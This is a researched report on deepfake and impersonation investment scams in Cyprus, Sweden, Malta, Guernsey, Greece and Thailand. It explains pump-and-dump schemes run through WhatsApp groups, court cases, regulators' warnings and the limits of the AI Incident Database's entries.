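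That same month CySEC warned that fraudsters were impersonating it with a fake website and posing as its officials, as Cyprus Mail reported in *CySEC warns investors over fake website and recovery fee scam* (2026). A.K. Group's recovery agents had used the names of other financial authorities in the same way.

Police continued to receive complaints, including one in September from a 61-year-old man in Paphos who reported losing more than €77,600 in two linked cryptocurrency scams. The first scam began with a social media advertisement in mid-February, but Cyprus Mail's *Paphos man loses more than €77,600 in cryptocurrency scams* (2026) does not indicate that the advertisement contained a deepfake. In October the police joined an Interpol campaign about criminals who use AI to imitate relatives and colleagues, according to Cyprus Mail's *Police warn of AI deepfake scams as relatives, friends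 impersonated* (2026).

By late November, attention had moved to the presidential election due in early 2028. Andreas Pimpisiis (2026) wrote in *Ποιος θα πει στους ψηφοφόρους τι είναι αληθινό το 2028;* ("Who will tell voters what is true in 2028?") that Cyprus still had no body responsible for countering deepfakes and alerting voters during a campaign. Cyprus and seven other member states had asked the European Union to act against malicious uses of AI, including impersonation. Christodoulides said in a speech in Dublin about election interference that "we are all vulnerable" to the technology.

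## Sweden: fake finance experts and the pumping and dumping of shares

Swedish savers lost around half a billion kronor (about US$52.5 million) during 2025 on real shares bought through real brokers, whereas the Cypriot victims sent money to trading platforms that did not exist. Some of the fraudsters behind the Swedish losses posed as well-known people in the country's finance world, including the journalist Gabriel Mellqvist and the investor Günter Mårder.

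The television channel TV4 reported the fraud on 24 October, in the earliest of the four articles listed under Incident 1256 in the AI Incident Database. The channel described fraudsters who had used AI to create false profiles, and a tip that seems to come from a trustworthy source online. Mårder told TV4, "Det gör ont" ("It hurts").

The total came from the public broadcaster, Sveriges Radio, whose *Small savers defrauded out of half a billion* (2025) put the number of victims at 5,000 or more. Mellqvist told its news programme that he felt "great frustration" and thought it sad that large companies did not take a hard line, according to Omni's *Savers are being deceived* (2025). He meant Meta, on whose platforms the fakes circulated. The broadcaster's English service reported in *Thousands of small savers in Sweden conned out of millions* (2025) that he was also frustrated by the damage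 to his professional reputation.

His profession made him useful to the scammers. Viewers more or less expect a financial journalist to talk about shares, but they may notice that it is odd for a head of government to recommend an investment.

Meta is not known to have replied to Mellqvist, but it did respond to another victim of impersonation, the economics columnist Martin Wolf. In The Irish Times' *Playing ‘whack-a-mole’ with Meta over my fraudulent avatars* (2025), Wolf wrote that Meta took down each batch of fake advertisements he reported and enrolled him in a facial-recognition system meant to find more. He thought the problem was shrinking until a colleague counted more than 1,700 of the advertisements. The European Commission has since preliminarily found that Meta fails to protect users from scam advertisements, according to 15min's *EK*.

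### What the half a billion kronor covers

Sveriges Radio's figure covers all pump-and-dump scams on social media that year, although the title of Incident 1256 attributes the whole loss to "Purportedly AI-Generated Deepfake Investment Ads". Omni credited the figure to Finansinspektionen (FI), Sweden's financial supervisory authority. None of the coverage breaks down the total by how the scammers found their victims. Scammers can run a pump and dump with a stolen photograph, an invented expert or no expert at all, so the figure doesn't show how much money came from deepfakes, or from the fake Mellqvist and the fake Mårder.

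Half a billion kronor divided among 5,000 people is 100,000 kronor each, or about US$10,500. Both totals are round numbers, and a few large losses may well have pulled up the average, as they did in Western Australia. Losses in this kind of fraud can be much larger. According to Money magazine's *Celebrity stock tip?*, 16 investors in Australia lost more than A$2.75 million in one month of 2026, or about A$172,000 each.

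Omni and Sveriges Radio did not explain how FI had counted. Pump and dumps are hard to count because the victims don't send money to a suspicious account. Anyone counting them has to identify the shares the fraudsters promoted, then separate the buyers who followed a tip from those who bought for their own reasons.

In *Bedragarna tar hjälp av AI* ("The fraudsters get help from AI"), Colliander (2026) reported a later FI figure that Swedish consumers lost nearly 1.5 billion kronor to investment fraud in 2025, based on information from about 200 financial institutions. This total may not include the half-billion kronor attributed to pump and dumps. FI's *Preventing Investment Fraud* (2024) defined investment fraud as a scheme in which "there is no actual investment or company", which excludes pump and dumps because the shares exist. If FI used the same definition for 2025, the half-billion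 is in addition to the 1.5 billion. Colliander doesn't say which definition FI used.

FI's 2024 report includes an estimate that criminals made 2.3 billion kronor from fraud in 2023. The later figure came from a survey of banks and other firms, so comparing the two doesn't show that fraud is falling.

### Videos, profiles or both

Atherton's summary of the incident mentions "fabricated videos and profiles", but the database's extracts from the four news reports mention no video. TV4 and Omni wrote of fake profiles made with AI, while the English service of Sveriges Radio called the same material "deepfake scam ads".

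Translation may have caused some of the confusion. In Swedish, a *finansprofil* is usually a prominent person in finance, and TV4 used the word that way in its headline. The database's English version of the radio report has "fake financial profiles", which could mean either fake Facebook accounts or faked celebrities. The difference matters because a fake account needs only a name and a copied photograph, so advice to look for mismatched lips and strange hands doesn't help people spot one.

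The Swedish scammers probably used both doctored photographs and deepfake videos, though there is little evidence for the videos. Wolf's impersonators used at least three deepfake videos and several doctored photographs. The Nordic bank Nordea has described a shift from still pictures to AI-generated video in celebrity scam advertisements across the region.

### How the scheme works

A pump and dump with a fake expert begins like the other scams, with an advertisement or post on social media. The cybersecurity company Group-IB, which investigated such schemes in Australia and the United States in 2026, found that some advertisements ran for only a few hours. Clicking from an Australian internet address led to a WhatsApp contact, while clicking from abroad led to a legitimate website. Investigators in other countries would therefore have had trouble seeing the scam.

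On WhatsApp, the target meets the supposed expert or an "assistant". Group-IB found more than 20 WhatsApp accounts posing as the same Australian economist. The target then joins a group in which other members post about the money they say they have made. New Zealand's Financial Markets Authority warns in *Pump and dump scam nets Kiwi investors* (2025) that these groups consist mainly of automated accounts that the scammers control.

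The first tips may be for shares in large companies such as Nvidia or Tesla. The scammers can't move the share prices of companies that size, but the tips are still useful to them. Members get used to buying on instruction, and if the price happens to rise, the expert looks skilful.

Next the expert recommends a much smaller company, in which the organisers already hold shares. Members buy through their own brokers and send a screenshot as proof. The screenshots presumably also help the organisers judge how much buying they have caused.

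A small company suits the organisers because few of its shares trade on a normal day. If sellers are offering 500 shares at $2.00, another 500 at $2.10 and 500 more at $2.25, a buyer who wants 1,500 shares at once has to accept all three offers, and the latest price is then $2.25. The $3,175 order has raised the price, and the paper value of every share the organisers own, by 12.5%. An order of the same value for Nvidia shares would not visibly change their price.

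The organisers turn that paper value into money by selling to the members. A target price helps keep the members from selling at the same time, because people waiting for a higher price hold on to their shares. Once the organisers have sold and the recommendations stop, few buyers remain at the higher price, and the share price collapses.

In the recovery scams that followed in New Zealand, the fraudsters promised victims compensation, then asked for identity documents and an application fee.

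### One share from November to February

In one recommendation that Group-IB followed, the scammers told group members on 6 November 2025 to buy a stock on the American Nasdaq exchange at $24.79 and wait for it to reach $29, a gain of 17%. The price peaked at $27.87 on 9 December and had fallen to $14.27 by February, according to Cyber Security News' *Scammers Use WhatsApp Groups to Coordinate Millions in Victim Trades*. A member who put in $1,000 would have had about $1,124 at the peak and $576 in February.

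Group-IB estimated that $1.5 million to $3 million of coordinated buying could have produced the 12.4% rise. That would take 1,500 to 3,000 people investing $1,000 each, or 150 to 600 people investing $5,000 to $10,000 each. A WhatsApp group holds up to 1,024 members, so Group-IB concluded that two or three groups would be enough. At $1,000 each, however, nearly all the members would have to be real, and the FMA found the opposite in New Zealand.

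Group-IB sells fraud-protection services and recommends its own products in the same publication, so it has an interest in making the threat look large. Its account of the share's price history also needs checking. Löw, in *187 Million Dollar Heist*, identified the share as EverQuote, an online insurance marketplace that Group-IB says had no part in any fraud. InsiderTrades' *Insider Selling* lists the prices at which EverQuote's chief executive sold some shares on three dates that winter, and the financial site Barchart gives another price from February.

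| Date | Price | Event |
|---|---|---|
| 6 November 2025 | $24.79 | Scammers tell members to buy |
| 9 December 2025 | $27.87 | Peak, when the organisers are said to have sold |
| 22 December 2025 | $27.25 | Chief executive sells shares |
| 20 January 2026 | $24.15 | Chief executive sells shares |
| Around 10 February 2026 | $14.75 | After a one-day fall of 10.9% |
| 20 February 2026 | $14.98 | Chief executive sells shares |

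Nearly two weeks after the organisers had supposedly sold out, the price was only about 2% below its peak. Six weeks after the peak, it was still within 3% of what the members had paid. The price collapsed later, partly for another reason. In the second week of February, a competitor, Insurify, launched an insurance-comparison app inside ChatGPT. Shares in American insurance brokers fell sharply, as Ross (2026) reported, and Barchart blamed the launch for EverQuote's 10.9% drop. The launch can't explain the whole collapse, since Barchart's figures imply that EverQuote's shares had already fallen to about $16.50 before that day.

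A few hundred small investors were also unlikely to move EverQuote's share price. InsiderTrades put the company's market value at $557 million when the share opened at $15.50, which implies almost $900 million at the price the members paid. Even $3 million of buying would be about a third of one percent of that. According to Barchart, the share had moved by more than 5% 26 times in a year, so a rise of 12.4% over a month was not unusual.

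The instruction to buy at $24.79 is good evidence that somebody tried to pump the share price. The price history does little to show that they succeeded, and even less to show that their selling caused the later losses.

Other cases fit the pattern better. Australia's markets regulator, ASIC, cited a share that rose rapidly to almost US$11 and soon fell to US$1. In Israel, a WhatsApp group that called itself a forum for financial education urged members to buy a share with the ticker symbol NTCL. The share rose steeply for a few days and then lost 90%, according to עזר (2026), whose title, *הפסדתי 800 אלף שקל בארבע דקות* ("I lost 800,000 shekels in four minutes"), is one member's account of the crash.

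### Why the usual checks fail

Regulators usually tell savers to check that a company is authorised. Finansinspektionen's *How to avoid being scammed* recommends looking it up in the authority's register. This works against most fake trading platforms, but it doesn't help against a pump and dump, because the saver buys the shares through their usual, authorised broker.

The saver may also be reassured that the company exists, its shares trade on a regulated exchange, and the price can be checked independently. A cautious victim of a fake platform may discover the fraud by trying to withdraw money, but a pump-and-dump victim can sell and withdraw at any time before the crash, perhaps at a profit. ASIC commissioner Alan Kirkland said "many victims don't realise they're being scammed" because they really do own the shares.

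Checking the expert's name doesn't help much either. A search confirms that Mellqvist and Mårder are real, reputable people who know about finance, but it can't show who is typing in the WhatsApp group. ASIC's chair, Sarah Court, gave a simpler rule when she advised people to assume that share tips sent through a messaging service are a scam, particularly if they arrive after someone responds to a social media post. People can follow this rule without judging whether a video is genuine.

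FI also advises waiting 24 hours before investing. That may stop a hurried purchase, but a group that has spent weeks building an investor's trust can easily keep it for another day.

Banks also see fewer warning signs. With a fake platform, the customer sends money to a new and possibly suspicious recipient. Here the money goes to a broker the customer already uses, and then to whoever is selling the share. The broker is in a better position because it can see many small customers suddenly buying shares in the same obscure foreign company. Group-IB recommends that trading platforms look for such patterns, though a broker would still have to distinguish a scam from ordinary online enthusiasm for a share.

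### Warnings from other countries

American investors had been reporting fake investment groups for two years before the Swedish case. FINRA, the self-regulatory body for American brokers, dates the surge in complaints to autumn 2023. In July 2025 the FBI warned the public about "ramp-and-dump" fraud, another name for the same scheme, and said complaints that mentioned it had risen by at least 300% compared with 2024. CBS News later reported an FBI figure of a 330% rise over a year. Both percentages were published without the underlying number of complaints, and publicity can lead more victims to come forward.

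*FBI Warns Investors of ‘Ramp-and-Dump’ Schemes* (2025) describes a scheme that barely depends on AI. The organisers secretly control a large part of a company's low-priced stock, pose as brokerage firms or well-known analysts, and spend weeks or months persuading members of an "investment club" to buy it.

New Zealand's FMA called the fraud the "latest version of the deepfake impersonation scam". By 6 October 2025, seven weeks after its first warning, the FMA had information that the advertisements were part of a global network for manipulating share prices. Some of the shares traded on Nasdaq, and some of the companies behind them operated from China. The FMA passed details to foreign regulators and alerted local banks and the businesses whose names the scammers were using.

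*Scammers Are Posing as Bank CEOs in WhatsApp Groups* (Chmiel, 2025) reports that Belgium's regulator, the FSMA, warned about similar WhatsApp groups in August 2025 and again at the start of October. The FSMA's *Beware of investment tips via WhatsApp* names ten people whose identities the fraudsters had used, including the economists Geert Noels and Bruno Colmant. It describes stolen names and logos but no deepfakes. The groups recommended American shares, but also promoted fake apps for trading cryptocurrency and ran lotteries that were probably a way of collecting personal data. A member who lost money on a share might therefore lose more on an app.

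Hong Kong's Securities and Futures Commission warned on 11 February 2026 that scammers were impersonating stock commentators to push thinly traded shares (Chmiel, 2026, *Fake Investment Gurus Strike Again, Lure Victims Into Manipulated Trades, SFC Warns*). ASIC reported a sharp rise in such scams the same year and suspected that the organisers were targeting people near retirement, who have savings to invest.

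The clearest account of deepfakes and share-pumping in the same campaign comes from Israel. Ynetnews reported in *AI-powered scam Hits Israeli investors, deepfakes and fake stocks fuel major losses* that scammers released dozens of fake videos of figures including Prime Minister Benjamin Netanyahu, the central bank governor Amir Yaron and the actress Gal Gadot, some with Russian subtitles. Meanwhile, people posing as financial experts tried to persuade victims through WhatsApp. The problem persisted, and on 1 December 2026 the country's securities authority issued an urgent warning about fraudsters who inflate the price of thinly traded shares and then disappear, according to Ariel (2026) in the business newspaper Globes.

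Nobody has publicly connected the Swedish fraud to any of these campaigns. Group-IB believes such an operation could move to a new country within days, according to Entrepreneur Middle East's *Investment Scams Using Deepfakes Could Spread to Gulf Markets, Cybersecurity Firm Warns*. That would fit the similar warnings from so many places, although separate gangs could be copying one another.

### What Swedish authorities and brokers have done

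FI has mainly published more warnings. It named 186 fake businesses in 2025, up from 12 in 2024, according to Placera's *Senaste artiklarna inom finansinspektionen* ("Latest articles on Finansinspektionen"). FI attributed the increase partly to new kinds of fraud and partly to being able to issue warnings faster, Colliander reported. The increase therefore does not mean that fraud grew fifteenfold.

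Realtid's *FI varnar* (2026) ("FI warns") reports that in June 2026 FI warned about 66 businesses, with names such as "Global BR Finance" and "Liberty Trust Finance", which promised small savers quick profits from AI-driven trading. These offers used the promise of AI to attract savers, whether or not the fraudsters had also used AI to make their advertisements. Realtid also reported that FI had recruited the head of Unga Aktiesparare, an association for young shareholders, as FI stepped up its work online.

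By mid-August FI had warned about 197 suspected fraudsters in 2026, more than in the whole of the previous year. Johansson (2026), in *FI*, reported that most of the attention went to fake investment platforms, which used professional-looking websites, invented reviews, false articles about celebrities and AI-generated content. FI also described fraudsters who copied established financial firms and others who ran recovery scams. Neither Johansson nor Colliander included pump and dump among the methods, so the 197 warnings are little help in judging whether the fraud that used Mellqvist and Mårder has grown or faded. A warning list is also a poor tool against this fraud, because a WhatsApp group that uses a famous name may have no company for FI to list.

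FI's legal powers are limited too. It supervises authorised firms, and it acknowledged in a 2024 report that sanctions don't work on a company that does not exist. The police are responsible for investigating the fraud, and they received almost 4,000 reports of investment fraud in 2023, over 50% more than the year before. According to FI's report, banks also closed some victims' accounts on the ground that the victims had contributed to money laundering. With their accounts, these victims lost the electronic identification that Swedes use for everyday business.

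No arrest or charge over the fake Mellqvist and Mårder has come to light. Two prosecutors from the Swedish Economic Crime Authority, Jonas Myrdal and Jan Leopoldson, have discussed pump and dump in general on the podcast Juridikens värld ("The world of law"). Its introduction mentions successful prosecutions but also explains why such cases are difficult to prosecute. Share prices fluctuate even without manipulation, and it is often unclear what caused a particular move, as the EverQuote example shows.

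Cases are easier to prosecute when the organisers live in the country and leave messages behind. In December 2025 an Australian court sentenced four people to imprisonment for using Telegram chats to pump up Australian shares, after they pleaded guilty to conspiring to rig the market. ASIC did not mention deepfakes in its account of the case.

Swedish banks and brokers have mostly offered advice. Amalia Krantz, a fraud expert at Nordea, said the scheme was not new and came in waves, and that scammers now put a well-known investor's name and picture in an advertisement. The online broker Nordnet tells customers to analyse a company themselves before buying its shares and never to install a program at someone else's request.

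## Malta, Guernsey, Greece and Thailand: ministers and news presenters

The other investment scams with politicians and news presenters in the February 2026 batch promoted invented trading schemes rather than real shares. In most of them, the fraudsters faked a newspaper page or television interview as well as a famous person's likeness. Only one case, in Malta, has a documented loss, and it is the only one known to have led to an arrest.

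The table adds a seventh record, on the Greek politician Yanis Varoufakis, which does not concern investments. The dates in the database mark different kinds of events, so they can't show which fake appeared first.

| Record | Channel | What the fake offered | Known loss | What happened on the recorded date |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1254, Thailand | Facebook | 500,000 baht in a month | None reported | 24 June 2025: real programme aired |
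| 1255, Thailand | Facebook | Five times the money through "Crystallum AI" | None reported | 28 August 2025: broadcaster exposed the fake |
| 1271, Greece | Facebook | "High-yield programs" | None reported | 14 November 2025: minister sued |
| 1288, Guernsey | Social media | A government investment scheme | None reported | 1 August 2025: unclear |
| 1289, Malta | Facebook | €1,000 a week from trading | €53,250, one victim | 28 July 2025: fake adviser first phoned the victim |
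| 1290, Malta | Social media and fake news pages | €850 a week through NethertoxAGENT | None documented | 27 October 2025: Budget Day |
| 1331, Greece | YouTube and other platforms | Nothing | None reported | 5 January 2026: Varoufakis wrote about the fakes |

### Malta: a victim who paid in cash

On 22 July 2025 a woman in Malta saw a Facebook video in which Prime Minister Robert Abela seemed to invite people to invest in trading. Two days later she saw similar videos of Joseph Muscat, a former prime minister, Simon Busuttil, a former opposition leader, and Ursula von der Leyen, President of the European Commission. The videos showed politicians from both main Maltese parties, so supporters of either would have found somebody they trusted, whether or not the fraudsters planned this.

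Times of Malta's *Woman scammed of €53k lifesavings after watching deepfake videos* (2025) gives the fullest account of the woman's later evidence in court. She clicked on a link and entered her mobile number. Seconds later, a caller with a British number encouraged her to invest €250. When her first bank transfer failed, the caller calmed her down and she paid from an account at another bank.

On 28 July a "financial advisor" who called herself Maria Lipinski took over, much as a second agent did at the call centre in Tbilisi. Lipinski phoned every day and had the woman install AnyDesk, the same remote-access program. A platform called Wealth Xpert showed a profit of about €30 a day. The videos had promised €1,000 a week, and when the woman asked why the profit was so low, Lipinski replied that she should invest €50,000.

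The woman kept her savings at home. She agreed to hand over €25,000, so the fraudsters sent a courier, who collected it in a brown envelope in the square at Żurrieq. Lipinski told her not to speak to the courier. When she tried to withdraw her supposed profits, Lipinski said that all funds were frozen and asked for another €30,000. She could raise only €16,000, so Lipinski offered to add €10,000 left by another client and €4,000 from trading.

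Lipinski then said she couldn't release the funds because the borrowed €10,000 hadn't come from the woman's own wallet, and gave her 48 hours to replace it. The woman handed over €12,000. Her four payments add up to the €53,250 that she described in court as practically all her life savings.

Somebody who claimed to work for a Belgian bank then demanded €20,000. The caller gave the woman five days to pay and threatened to sue her for money laundering if she didn't. She turned to her daughter, who looked at the messages and said, "Ma, that's ChatGPT." The daughter was right that it was a scam, but she based her guess about ChatGPT on the style of the writing, and no published account confirms it.

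### What the accused is said to have done

The police asked the victim to stay in touch with the fraudsters and gave her €10,000 in counterfeit notes to hand over. Officers arrested a woman who came to the square and took the package. They had told the victim that they had never before had a victim who dealt in cash. The cash probably made the arrest possible, because someone had to collect it in person, which a bank transfer or cryptocurrency payment doesn't require.

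The accused is a 24-year-old Ukrainian with a British residence permit and no fixed address in Malta, according to Newsbook's *Ukrainian woman accused of using deepfake PM video in cryptocurrency scam* (2025). Prosecutors charged her with money laundering, fraud, making illicit gains and involvement in organised crime. She pleaded not guilty. The magistrate refused bail after the prosecution argued that she might flee and raised concerns about links to a criminal network. The court froze €63,000 of her assets. No verdict had come to light by early December 2026.

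The title of the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1289* describes Abela as "Reportedly Deepfaked by a Ukrainian National", which goes well beyond the published evidence. The three news reports behind the entry describe the accused collecting an envelope, but none describes any proof that she made the video or paid to advertise it.

Her role beyond that is uncertain. According to MaltaToday's *Woman arraigned after several scammed by AI video featuring Robert Abela*, the court was told at the first hearing that the victim "kept talking to the suspect" to arrange the meeting, which would make the accused more than a courier. But the victim testified that she had never seen the accused before, so other people must have collected the earlier envelopes. After the arrest, Lipinski phoned the victim and threatened her, saying, "We will get her out in no time," so the adviser was still free unless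 two people were using the name.

The database also lists Lipinski as having used the deepfake, although the victim accepted under cross-examination that the name might be false. MaltaToday's *Woman lost her entire lifesavings in deepfake scam featuring Robert Abela* notes that she had never spoken to the adviser on a video call. The entry's list of AI systems involved includes Telegram and AnyDesk, which the fraudsters used for messages and remote access, but not ChatGPT, the only AI product the victim mentioned in her reported testimony.

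A police inspector told the court that various people had fallen for the video, but only this woman's loss is on record. In November 2023, an earlier Maltese victim, a 45-year-old man, lost about €70,000 in eight days after believing a fake Facebook video in which Prime Minister Abela and a journalist seemed to recommend an investment. Illum's *Tilef €70,000 fi tmint ijiem wara li emmen filmat falz* ("He lost €70,000 in eight days after believing a fake video") reports that an appeal court upheld an order for his bank to partly compensate him.

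### Malta: the Budget Day articles

Hours after Malta's budget in October 2025, a different set of fakes spread on Maltese social media. They looked like Times of Malta interviews in which ministers praised an AI-powered trading platform called NethertoxAGENT. A single payment of €215 would supposedly guarantee €850 a week, or €44,200 a year. The timing may have been deliberate, since readers would expect ministers to talk about money that day.

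In *Deepfake scam articles impersonate ministers after Budget Day* (2025), Times of Malta examined forged articles that imitated its own. Several pages contained deepfake videos of the minister Silvio Schembri, whose imitated voice the newspaper found passable but imperfect. In one article, invented journalists from MaltaToday, Newsbook, the Malta Independent, the broadcaster TVM and other outlets questioned Schembri at length. Another carried the byline of a real Times of Malta journalist, Matthew Bonanno.

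The fraudsters paired genuine photographs of financial experts, including the head of the Malta Financial Services Authority, with made-up testimonials. Other pages used logos to present large local businesses and state bodies as supporters of the scheme.

The scammers were careless about details. The web address was sicilyunwrapped.com. "Claire", supposedly a 45-year-old shopkeeper from Mosta, had the face of Rosianne Cutajar, a Labour member of parliament. Her profits had supposedly helped pay her son's university fees.

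According to the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1290*, the scam reportedly caused financial losses and concerned the police. But the Times of Malta article it cites mentions no victim of NethertoxAGENT and no investigation into it. The article says only that online scams in general are a growing burden on the authorities, and refers back to the woman who lost her savings to the fake Abela. The entry also cites a report from a fact-checking site, which has the same headline and opening as the Times of Malta article.

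Lovin Malta reported that Alex Agius Saliba, a Maltese member of the European Parliament, pressed the European Union to be tougher on platforms that earn money from scam advertisements. In January 2026 the Maltese government announced that it was preparing amendments against malicious deepfakes. The Malta Independent's opinion article *Criminalising the malicious use of deep fakes* (2026) lists harassment, blackmail and bullying as the amendments' targets, but not investment fraud.

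### What a forged news page adds to a forged face

Fraudsters were forging news pages well before they had convincing deepfakes. For OCCRP's *Down the Bitcoin Funnel* (2020), journalists analysed 800,000 leaked fake news stories from one marketing company's library. Almost 15,000 of the stories, in 11 languages, used dozens of celebrities to promote fake cryptocurrency investments. Many appeared to come from mainstream news organisations.

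Ingrid Hernvall, a ceramic artist in Stockholm, saw a story of this kind on Facebook, laid out like a newspaper article and featuring two Swedish television stars whom she and her daughter trusted. She invested the money from the sale of her house and lost more than US$300,000. OCCRP's account of her case does not mention a video.

By 2023 scammers were pairing politicians with presenters. EU DisinfoLab (2023) found an advertisement that used the Belgian Prime Minister, Alexander De Croo, and a presenter from the broadcaster RTBF, along with the broadcaster's logo. The video that deceived the Maltese man that November also paired a politician with a presenter.

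In an advertisement without a news setting, nobody confirms that the prime minister endorsing the product is genuine. In a news interview, the presenter or newspaper seems to confirm it, because viewers assume that a newsroom knows whom it is interviewing. The interview also gives a minister a reason to be discussing investments, and invented journalists can raise the reader's doubts so that the minister can dispel them.

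*Deepfakes and investment scams*, from the Cyber Security Centre for the Isle of Man, gives much the same explanation for fake interviews with the island's Chief Minister, which scammers presented as the work of local news organisations. The explanation is reasonable, but no published test has compared how many people pay when a scam imitates a news organisation and when it doesn't.

Scammers can copy a news page without AI, so it is an easy way to support a mediocre video. But the copy also gives readers more to check. They can see that sicilyunwrapped.com isn't the Times of Malta's address without having to study Schembri's lip movements.

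### Thailand: a broadcaster checks its own presenters

In 2025, the fact-checking service of the public broadcaster Thai PBS twice exposed fakes of presenters from the broadcaster's English-language channel, Thai PBS World. In the first, a fake presenter introduced an interview with Anne Jakrajutatip, the head of Miss Universe, who invited viewers to invest online. Thai PBS (2025) reported that the supposed return on 8,000 baht was 500,000 baht in one month, which is more than 62 times the original sum and an even more extreme promise than the fake Roger Cook's.

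The fraudsters took footage from a programme broadcast on 24 June, and their version circulated on Facebook until about the middle of July, according to the AI Incident Database. The fake had probably stopped circulating by the time Thai PBS published its findings on 22 July.

The second fake promoted "Crystallum AI" and probably circulated throughout August. It imitated the presenter Patchari Raksawong and two well-known business figures, Toss Chirathivat and Kalin Sarasin. According to the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1255*, the original clip was traced to a 2013 report by the Japanese broadcaster NHK. Old footage from abroad is useful to a forger because few local viewers will recognise it.

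Thai PBS told its audience that Thai PBS World Tonight, the programme the fraudsters had copied, is only in English, so a clip of it in any other language must be fake. The broadcaster added that it is a non-profit organisation, that people should immediately be suspicious of such clips, and that they could send doubtful ones to its team.

The language test is better than looking for odd lips or hands because it will still work when the software improves. But it only works for viewers who know the programme. Thai speakers who never watch the English-language news are the most likely to see nothing wrong with a Thai version.

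### Greece: a lawsuit, and a politician with nothing to sell

Greece's finance minister, Kyriakos Pierrakakis, and his ministry filed a lawsuit on 14 November 2025 against the unknown operators of a Facebook page, according to Greek City Times' *Greek Finance Minister Sues Facebook Page Over Deepfake Investment Scam* (2025). The page had run advertisements with a deepfake video in which he appeared to urge citizens to invest in "high-yield programs". The ministry said the video had "no connection to reality". Neither the article nor AI Incident Database's *Incident 1271* names a company behind the offer or anyone who lost money.

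In February 2025, police had already uncovered a Greek network that used deepfakes of the doctor Sotiris Tsiodras, the journalist Nikos Hatzinikolaou and other celebrities to sell counterfeit drugs.

In a later Greek case, fraudsters used a forged story that also appeared in other countries. OECD's *AI-Generated Deepfake Scam Targets Greek Central Bank Governor* (2026) dates the Bank of Greece's warning to February 2026. The bank warned about fake articles in which its governor, Yannis Stournaras, clashed with well-known journalists. Euro2day's *False articles with deepfake images of Yannis Stournaras* reports that, according to the bank, fraudsters were using the same scenario in other eurozone countries. By July, Thai PBS World was exposing a Thai version, in which a former central bank governor supposedly stormed out of an interview with the journalist Suthichai Yoon.

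The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1331* describes videos of Varoufakis, a former Greek finance minister, that contain fabricated political statements but no investment offer. Atherton leaves the record out of his examples of fraud, and it doesn't belong in a count of investment scams either.

In *I'm watching myself on YouTube saying things I would never say*, Varoufakis (2026) describes how a colleague congratulated him on a talk. He watched the video but couldn't remember recording it. A couple of minutes in, he noticed that it showed him at his desk in Athens, wearing a blue shirt that had never left his island home. Hundreds of such deepfakes followed on YouTube and elsewhere. Some mixed things he might have said with things he never would, and new ones in January 2026 showed him commenting on events in Venezuela.

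He filled in forms asking Google, Meta and other companies to remove them. Some of the channels and videos disappeared a week or more later but returned at once under other names, and he gave up within days.

The channels' purpose is unclear. Englundmacro's blog post *Europe's Economic Collapse Is Now Mathematically Inevitable* (2025) reproduces one channel's disclaimer, which describes the channel as "fan-made" and educational and discloses that the voice is synthesized. The blogger wondered whether Russian trolls in Turkey were responsible, but gave no evidence. The channels could also have been earning money from advertising. DW has found accounts that lay AI-generated voices over real footage of politicians to make fake news items about invented policies. Those accounts do not sell investments either.

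### Guernsey, and why a small place gets its own fake

Fraudsters also used a deepfake in Guernsey, an island in the English Channel with around 65,000 people. They circulated video and images that appeared to show its chief minister, Lindsay de Sausmarez, recommending an investment, along with fake local press articles. Soleil Radio's *Guernsey's senior politician targeted in AI scam* adds that a local television reporter seemed to be interviewing her about a government scheme, and that the text called her "Mr".

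De Sausmarez told the BBC she hoped "most people would quickly realise it's fake", but asked islanders to warn anyone vulnerable. In the BBC's *AI scam targets islanders with fake minister posts*, the police said any story in which the island's politicians asked for payment or investment was a scam. Nobody reported a loss.

The wrong title suggests that the fraudsters used a template and changed the name but forgot the rest. A notice from the island's regulator, the Guernsey Financial Services Commission's *FortuixAgent* (2025), also suggests they used one. On 7 July 2025 it warned of a fake Guernsey Press article that promoted a company called FortuixAgent and included the regulator's logo in a bogus account statement. The notice doesn't mention de Sausmarez, so this may have been a separate scam.

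Two months earlier, the Cyprus Consumers Association had listed FortuixAgent among the platforms in a warning. New Zealand's regulator, the FMA, noted in its *Deepfake video scam warning* (2024) that such schemes frequently change their names, so the appearance of the same name on two islands within a short time is more significant. The two frauds probably shared a supplier or template, though not necessarily an owner. The similarity to the name NethertoxAGENT is even weaker evidence of a connection.

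Several fakes also circulated in Guernsey's neighbour Jersey, which has just over 100,000 people. In one from May 2025, Chief Minister Lyndon Farnham appeared to tell the ITV presenter Emma Volney about a government-backed programme paying £800 a week, according to Comsure's *Jersey cyber security experts warn islanders to protect themselves* (2025). Bailiwick Express' *Public investment scam video prompts warning from cyber security director* describes another that used altered footage of former chief minister John Le Fondré. In January 2026, two serving ministers appeared in a fake television interview about a government-run platform, according to Soleil Radio's *Warning issued over scam investment social posts*.

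No fraudster has explained why they target such small places, so the reasons have to be inferred from what is known about costs and returns. Adding a small place takes little extra work. Unit 42's *The Emerging Dynamics of Deepfake Scam Campaigns on the Web*, by researchers at a security company, describes dozens of campaigns that each typically targeted a single country. The campaigns used similar infrastructure and tactics, so the researchers believed that one group was probably behind many of them. Such a group can adapt an existing scam to Guernsey with a new face, a cloned voice and a copy of the local newspaper, and it can use the same call centre for every English-speaking island.

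One victim's money can then cover the cost of the whole scam. The Maltese woman lost €53,250, far more than the US$5 a month that ElevenLabs once charged for a voice-cloning subscription, though the fraudsters also had to pay for advertising and staff. Advertisers can choose where their advertisements appear, so they can avoid paying to show Guernsey's chief minister to people who don't know who she is.

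Small places can also be lucrative for fraudsters. People on the Isle of Man lost £1.2 million to investment scams in 2024, or about £14 for each of its roughly 84,000 residents. Western Australia's reported losses that year were about A$6.50 a head, a little over £3. The comparison is rough, because the two places collect reports differently and one large loss can change either total.

Local knowledge may also help the scammers. Many people have heard that scams use Elon Musk's face, but islanders are used to seeing their chief minister talk to a familiar local presenter on the news. However, a warning from the police or the minister can reach most of a small island within a day, and some residents will know the minister well enough to ask her whether the endorsement is real.

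## How Meta and YouTube sold, screened and removed the advertisements

The fake Roger Cook appeared in a paid advertisement on YouTube, and a Facebook page ran advertisements with the fake Greek finance minister. Each platform had a chance to check the video before showing it. Far more is public about Meta's checks than about Google's, because Reuters reviewed internal Meta documents covering four years. Reuters' articles appear in The Pulitzer Prizes' *Jeff Horwitz and Engen Tham of Reuters*.

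The investigation has its own entry, the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1268*, dated 6 November 2025. Atherton cited it in his February roundup.

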